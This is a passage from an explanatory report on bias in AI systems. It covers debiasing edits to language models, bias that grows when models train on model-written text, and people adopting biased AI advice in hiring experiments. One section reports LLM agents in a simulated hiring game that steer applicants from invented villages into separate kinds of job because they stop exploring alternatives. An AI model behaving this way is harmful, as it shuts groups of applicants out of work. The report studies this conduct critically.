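A similar edit had the opposite effect in a study of recommendations. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of films, books or games that someone had liked and asked for ten more. They ran each request twice, changing only a sentence such as "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man".

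The internal score measures how much the activations differ between the two requests. The output score compares the two lists of recommendations, giving more weight to titles near the top, and ranges from 0 if the lists are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common.

The researchers then removed the gender direction from the five layers most sensitive to gender. In the most extreme case, film recommendations from Qwen3-32B, the internal score fell 7.8-fold while the output score rose 113%, from 0.359 to 0.764. A smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern less strongly. Its output score rose from 0.400 to 0.499 for films and from 0.381 to 0.588 for books. Of the study's six comparisons for the edit, only these three were measured, and the other three are estimates.

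The output score shows how much the lists differ, not whether one is better or more stereotyped, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the edited model treated women worse. The edit may instead have made the model less stable. A model writes its list one title at a time, and each title affects the next, so a tiny difference early in the list can produce a very different list. To check this, the researchers could compare lists from two requests that differ in some harmless way, such as punctuation, before and after the edit.

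### When correcting one bias affects another

Karvonen and Marks measured bias only by race and gender, the two traits their edits targeted. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for side effects on other kinds of bias. They tested ten small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and four corrections: an instruction, direction removal in one layer, direction removal in five layers, and BiasEdit, which changes some of the model's parameters. Each correction targeted stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, and they then measured all four kinds of stereotype.

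The test gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that makes no sense. The main score combines two results:

score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model rates at least one sensible continuation above the senseless one. S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal.

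The corrections significantly improved this score for the intended bias in 20.6% of the 160 experiments, but significantly worsened it in 31.5% of the checks on the other three kinds of bias. Corrections aimed at race, for example, lowered the average score by 1.7 points for race and 3.2 points for profession.

These figures don't show how often stereotyping increased, because the score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. For example, a model with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60 scores 72. If a correction lowers S to 55 and coherence to 78, the score falls to 70.2 even though the model is less stereotyped.

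On stereotyping alone, BiasEdit reduced the intended bias in 72.5% of its runs, compared with 45% for the instruction, 42.5% for removal from five layers and 35% for removal from one layer. The other three methods did no better than chance, since shifting scores at random would lower about half of them. BiasEdit may have had an advantage because it learned from the same set of examples that the researchers used for testing.

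Correcting one bias sometimes reduced another. The three largest such improvements all came from BiasEdit. In two of them the model also became more coherent, but in the third its coherence fell by more than 20%. The results for religion are the least certain because the test had only 78 examples, so one changed answer moves S by 1.3 points.

Chand and colleagues think correcting one bias can affect others because models learn overlapping representations of traits such as religion, ethnicity and gender. Text about religion, for example, often also mentions ethnicity and gender roles. They suggest correcting biases one at a time, starting with those that overlap least with the rest.

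### Why internal edits succeed in one study and fail in another

The three studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the conflict. Karvonen and Marks counted how often each group got an interview. Lu and colleagues counted any change in a list, and Chand and colleagues' main score combined stereotyping with coherence. A single edit could equalise interview rates, make lists less stable and reduce coherence.

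How much a small disturbance changes the output also depends on the task. A hiring decision has two possible answers, so it changes only in borderline cases, whereas a list of ten films can change in many ways.

The edits also differed. Karvonen and Marks moved activations to a midpoint in every layer, while Chand and colleagues removed the direction completely from either one layer or five. The trouble Karvonen and Marks had with Gemma-3 suggests that complete removal can seriously damage a model.

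Model size explains less of the difference between the studies' results. Chand and colleagues found that smaller models generally lost more coherence, but the most severe failure in the recommender study came from a model with 32 billion parameters, larger than any that Karvonen and Marks edited. A fairer comparison would apply the midpoint edit to the recommenders and score all the studies' models on hiring decisions, stability and untargeted biases.

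So far, the hiring results are good evidence that an edit can close gaps by race and gender in interview recommendations, but they don't show whether the edited model treats applicants of different ages or religions fairly.

### Current models and real recruitment

The PNAS study has the most recent evidence on commercial models, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. It covers bias and instructions, but not internal edits. Christian and Mazor tested blinding on GPT-4.1 and a small open model, using short scenarios instead of CVs. Karvonen and Marks edited only open models, because outsiders can't change the internals of GPT or Claude. An employer that uses GPT or Claude can redact CVs or rewrite its prompt, but would need the developer to make an internal edit.

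All of these results come from experiments, and none of the studies followed real applicants to see who got a job. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that the PNAS study used English and the American labour market, and did not measure lost wages.

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, from July 2026, describes a test of two recruitment platforms. The same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Anyone checking such a platform for bias would have to submit each version of a CV many times, because a single pair of scores could differ by chance. One applicant might not notice a consistent bias of two or three per cent, but it could still affect many people across thousands of applications.

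The platforms also scored generic AI-written CVs higher than human-written ones, even when the AI versions left out obvious information. That gives applicants a reason to have a model write their CVs. If it writes as the models in the PNAS study did, women's CVs will stress their helpfulness, even with the names removed.

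## Feedback after release: synthetic training data, agents that learn and users who imitate

Language models now write some of the CVs that other models score, and a released model can pass on its bias when text like this ends up in the training data of later models. This can happen faster than in the policing loop, where officers had to find crimes before the records changed, because a language model can write thousands of new records in an hour. A released model can also form new biases from the results of its own decisions, and people who see its advice can pick up its biases.

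### How rare cases drop out of model-written text

Suppose 1% of the biographies in a collection describe people with a rare background. A model learns this share exactly and writes 100 new biographies, which replace the old ones as training data for the next model. The chance that none of the 100 describes someone with the rare background is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, later models can't bring the background back, because it is no longer in their training data. If each new model repeats this process, the chance that the background has disappeared after five rounds is about 73%.

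With 10,000 new biographies per round instead of 100, the chance of losing the background in any one round is practically zero. Bad luck alone is therefore mainly a risk for things that are rare even in a huge collection, such as a dialect with few speakers.

Rare cases can also disappear because of how models choose words. Developers often run a model at a *temperature* below 1, a setting that makes likely words even likelier. In a choice between two words,

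new odds = old odds^(1/temperature)

Suppose 10% of the nurses in the training data are men, so the odds of "she" against "he" are 9 to 1. At a temperature of 1, about 10% of the nurses in the biographies the model writes are men. At 0.9, the odds become 11.5 to 1, and the share of men falls to 8.0%. If the next model learns from that text and the process repeats, men make up 2.4% of nurses after five rounds, however many biographies each model writes.

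Mixing in human text limits the loss. The table assumes a temperature of 0.9 and human text in which 10% of nurses are men.

| Human-written share of each round's training data | Men among nurses in the training data, in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | Approaches 0% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 8.2% |
| All | 10% |

In this example a little human text prevents men from vanishing, but it takes a lot to keep their share close to the original.

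Taori and Hashimoto present a more general theory in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022). Bias stays fairly stable if a model's outputs behave like random samples from its training data, but it can grow if the model exaggerates the most common pattern. Exaggeration can also make a model more accurate. If 90% of the nurses in a dataset are women, a program that labels every nurse "she" is right 90% of the time, while one that labels a random 10% of them "he" is right only 82% of the time. A developer who chooses the more accurate program would therefore choose the one that leaves out men.

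### Five rounds of biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested whether such a loop increases gender bias. The researchers trained a small language model (0.5 billion parameters) on 27,752 human-written biographies, split evenly among 28 professions. The model then wrote replacement biographies, which the researchers used as the next training data. They repeated this for five rounds.

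After each round, the model read human-written biographies it had not seen and chose between each person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. The researchers measured the equal opportunity gap between men and women for each profession. They combined the 28 gaps by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so a few large gaps count heavily.

The model wrote the biographies either by completing the openings of human ones or by writing whole biographies after seeing three human examples. Each round of training either continued with the same model or went back to an earlier version.

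| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | not run |
| Completed openings, same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Whole biographies, same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Completed openings, earlier version | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
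| Whole biographies, earlier version | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

When the same model kept learning from openings it had completed, the gap grew from 13.18 to 19.38 points. By the end, it recognised male nurses 43 points less often than female nurses, up from 9 at the start. When choosing between "attorney" and "paralegal", it recognised female attorneys 49 points less often than male attorneys, up from 21.

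Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before a model's general ability collapses. The first round supports this conclusion, because the gap widened in all four synthetic settings while the score on a general knowledge test fell by at most 1.6 points from 42.1%. With human text, the gap never rose above its starting level, so the model-written text probably caused the increase.

The evidence for a steady build-up is much weaker. With whole biographies and the same model, the gap peaked in the second round and then fell almost back to where it began. By then the model had become worse at recognising professions overall and scored 24.6% on general knowledge, about what guessing would achieve, so the smaller gap was hardly a recovery. On a separate test of preference for stereotyped sentences, the model that completed openings went from 57.8% to 61.3% after one round but ended at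 55.6%. But on a third bias test, that model's score rose in every round and doubled overall.

Some of the change looks like noise. In that setting, the gap for physicians went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12 in consecutive rounds. If it had stayed at 5, the overall gap in the fourth round would have been 18.6 instead of 20.4. The researchers give no margins of error for the overall gap.

They also stress that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, kept improving while bias got worse. But they measured it on each round's own training text, and text written by a similar model is easy to predict, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model was otherwise working well. Synthetic text also can't explain all of the lost general knowledge, since four extra rounds of training on human-written biographies cut the general knowledge score to 34.6%, almost as low as the 33.8%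 reached after four rounds on openings completed by a model.

### What a developer could do about it

The experiment was harsher than ordinary training. The researchers discarded each batch of synthetic text after one round, did not filter it, and used only one kind of document. Developers can mix synthetic text with many kinds of human text and choose what to keep. The model was also tiny by current standards, and the researchers say larger ones may react differently.

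Proskurina and colleagues cite research in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced the general loss of quality, but they didn't test how much would keep the gender gap from growing. It probably also matters which human text is kept. The gap grew even though about half of each completed biography was human-written. That half was the opening, which would often reveal the person's gender, and the model wrote the rest. Keeping whole human biographies alongside the synthetic ones would preserve examples of what male nurses actually do.

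In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested a more active correction. They simulated generations of models that learned from their predecessors' output and found that accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities could all decline, even when the original data were unbiased. Selecting the examples in each training batch to represent groups more fairly made the later models fairer than they were without the correction.

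Like Amsterdam's reweighting, this corrective sampling requires data on each example's group. It also can't restore examples that have already disappeared from the data. If only one biography of a male nurse is left, sampling it a hundred times still provides information about only one man. Correcting early, or archiving the original human-made data, is safer.

### A hiring game with invented groups

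A model can start treating groups differently even without biased training data. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had more than a dozen language models play a game of advising the mayor of an invented town on hiring. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a job and one new applicant from each of four villages (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), recommended one of them, and earned a point if that person did well.

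There were 20 jobs in four categories, from lawyers and managers to janitors and dishwashers. Every applicant, whatever their village, had a 90% chance of success in every job. In a check with single vacancies, five of the models showed no consistent initial link between villages and types of job.

The researchers scored how far each village ended up in its own kind of work:

score = 2 − average over villages of H, where H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

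Here *p* is the share of a village's hires that fall in each job category. If a village's hires are spread evenly over the four categories, H is 2 and the score is 0. The score is 1 if each village's hires are split evenly between two categories, and 2 if they are all in one. Random choices usually give a score a little above 0, because 40 hires rarely divide evenly among the four categories.

The models sorted the villages into different jobs more than human players did, and newer and larger models tended to do so more strongly. GPT-4o scored 1.11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.42 when set up as agents that used a software tool to assign people to jobs. Newer models generally do better on standard bias tests, but those tests present one question at a time and can't detect a preference that builds up over 40 decisions.

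### Too little exploration

The models went wrong because they stopped trying alternatives. Suppose a model recommends an Aima applicant for a job as a janitor, and the applicant succeeds, as nine in ten would. When a dishwasher's job comes up, Aima has one success in similar work and the other villages have no record. A model that maximizes points picks an Aima applicant again, succeeds again, and never learns that a Tufa applicant would have done just as well. Lenders likewise don't find out whether the people they refuse would have repaid.

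Favouring one village doesn't make the mayor's hires less successful here, because about 90% succeed whoever gets the job. An employer who tracked only performance would therefore see no problem, even though the people of Tufa would never get that kind of work.

In another version the villages did differ, with success rates from 75% to 90% depending on the job category. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best village for a job 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the rounds to 80 didn't help. But the test was very hard, because even 80 rounds, if divided equally, give only five hires per village in each category, too few to tell 90% from 75% reliably.

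### Paying the model to vary its choices

Wu and colleagues tried several remedies. Cutting every applicant's chance of success to 10% made the models explore more, because their first choices usually failed, but only two combinations of model and prompt did better than random choice. Employers also can't make jobs harder in order to correct a bias. With success rates that GPT-4o had rated as realistic for each job, GPT-4o scored 0.82, or 0.60 when it reasoned first.

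More information about applicants also helped. In a version about resettling refugees, adding age and education lowered the score by 0.70 on average, and adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The models relied less on ethnic group when they had other details to explain why a placement worked.

Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that the town valued diversity, had a limited effect, as instructions often did in CV screening. A change in the reward worked far better. The mayor now paid an extra bonus for each hire:

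bonus = 1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from that village in that job category)

If the model has already hired two people from Aima as janitors or dishwashers, hiring a third person from Aima for one of these jobs earns it an expected 1.23 points (0.9 plus a bonus of 0.33). Hiring the first person from Tufa earns it an expected 1.9 points (0.9 plus a bonus of 1). With this bonus, almost every model spread jobs more evenly than random choice would, and more evenly than people offered the same bonus, though Gemini remained biased.

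The bonus would be hard to use outside the game. When the researchers gave each village a type of job that it really was best at, the bonus reduced successful hires. And an employer that rewarded its software for varying the race of the people it hired would probably break US discrimination law. Hiding the group from the model would be simpler, as long as the rest of the application didn't reveal it.

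### How close the game is to real hiring

The game gave a model little besides a group name, told it immediately whether each hire had worked out, and let it see the whole history. In the CV-screening experiments described earlier, by contrast, a model scored applicants without learning how any of them turned out. An employer might wait a year to find out whether a hire was good, and would never find out how the people it rejected would have done. The result is therefore more useful as a warning about agents that keep and act on records of their own decisions than as a description of today's screening tools.

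With real groups, existing stereotypes also affect the sorting. When the researchers replaced the villages with white, black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs stereotypically linked to each group, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted applicants strongly by group, with scores from 1.21 to 1.52. The pattern varied much less between runs than it had with the villages, so it came mostly from associations the models already had.

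Accidental preferences would differ between employers' agents, but shared stereotypes could create the same monoculture problem as a shared hiring test. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared hiring decisions by models from ten providers and found that the rate of systemic exclusion, in which people are shut out across the labour market, ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on demographic group. It cites a British survey in which 62% of companies used AI for hiring.

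### People who learn from a biased algorithm

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) starts with a small human error. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

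The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it labeled the faces "more sad" 65% of the time. A classifier trained on correct answers was 96% accurate and showed almost no bias. The amplification came from inconsistent labels. When the researchers trained a classifier on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it labeled the faces "more sad" every time. If the faces don't help predict the label, the best guess is always the more common label, as with "she" for nurses.

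New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave an initial answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change their own. The participants learned the classifier's bias. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before these trials, and in the last block their initial answers were "more sad" 61.4% of the time.

To find out whether people were reacting to the answers or to the word "AI", the researchers varied both.

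| Real source of the answers | What participants were told | How often they switched when it disagreed | "More sad" by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 54.6% |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | No significant change |

People deferred to the answer about two to three times as often when they believed it came from a machine. But the biased classifier also influenced people who thought it was a person, probably because its errors were more consistent than a human's.

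In another experiment, an accurate algorithm had the opposite effect. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After they worked with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their estimates rose by about 2 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large.

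A third experiment, closer to ordinary life, used the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose pictures of financial managers showed white men 85% of the time. One hundred people chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, saw either some of these pictures or abstract patterns, and then chose again. They initially picked the white man 32% of the time. Those who saw the generated pictures picked him significantly more often afterwards, and those who saw the patterns did not.

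Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but in the faces experiment they didn't train a second classifier on the answers of the people whom the first had made more biased. They therefore didn't test whether the bias would keep growing, though it's a reasonable guess that it would. People reading a CV also have more information, and more time to disagree, than people judging blurred emotions in half a second.

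### Choosing candidates with biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied that situation directly in a University of Washington experiment. In it, 528 people acted as recruiters in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 jobs. Each scenario had five male candidates: two white men and two Asian, black or Hispanic men with equally good CVs, and one clearly unqualified man. Participants had four minutes to choose three. Anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to pick two from one racial group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got the majority.

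The researchers simulated the recommendations. They set the moderate levels of bias to match or reverse the bias they had measured in real language models that ranked CVs. These results are for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
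| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the others | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only the others | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups about equally when they had no AI or an unbiased AI. They followed a biased AI whichever group it favored, and resisted a little only when its bias was total.

A low opinion of the advice gave people limited protection from its bias. Those who called the advice poor were still far less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates. Among those who said the advice was unimportant, extreme bias that fitted common stereotypes moved choices by 4 points on average, while equally extreme bias against the stereotypes moved them by 49, perhaps because people didn't recognise it as bias.

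Some participants took an implicit association test about race and status before choosing candidates, as employees do in some workplace bias training. Their choices were less stereotyped by about 13 percentage points, which Wilson and colleagues present as a benefit in their abstract. The effect of task order varied significantly with the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The test is inexpensive and worth trying again, but this evidence is too weak to treat it as a safeguard yet.

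The design made it easy to follow the AI's advice, because the four qualified candidates were equally good and the AI never recommended the unqualified man. The researchers also excluded trials in which participants chose him, so the study can't show whether people would accept a worse candidate on an AI's recommendation. The participants were online volunteers with no job to fill, though the researchers' exploratory analysis found no sign that hiring experience made a difference.

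Apart from that, the set-up is fairly close to how recruiters use AI now. A recruiter with a shortlist, little time and a machine's recommendation often has to choose between several candidates of similar quality. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

### Human review as a safeguard

Many companies and regulators count on human review to catch a model's bias. The hiring experiment suggests that it mostly won't when candidates are similarly qualified. Results outside the laboratory suggest the same. Doctors who could overrule the American cost score corrected little of its bias, and British officers who compared two pictures of different men still made an arrest.

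Reviewers have trouble catching bias partly because they judge one case at a time, as do the raters who help train chatbots, and some biases appear only across many cases. To detect these, an employer could regularly compare each group's selection rate after review with its rate when the same recruiters work without recommendations.

The common suggestion that reviewers decide before they see the model's answer should help at first, because the recommendation can't influence a choice already made. But participants in the faces experiment always answered before they saw the model's answer, and their initial answers still became more biased. Recruiters who work with the same model for months might need periods of working without it, and their employer would need to check whether their judgement returns to what it was.

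Human review still has uses that these experiments didn't test, such as noticing that a CV belongs to someone else, hearing an appeal, and taking responsibility for the decision. Correcting the recommendations before anyone sees them looks like a more promising way to reduce bias, since people given unbiased advice in Wilson and colleagues' experiment chose evenly without any training or warning.
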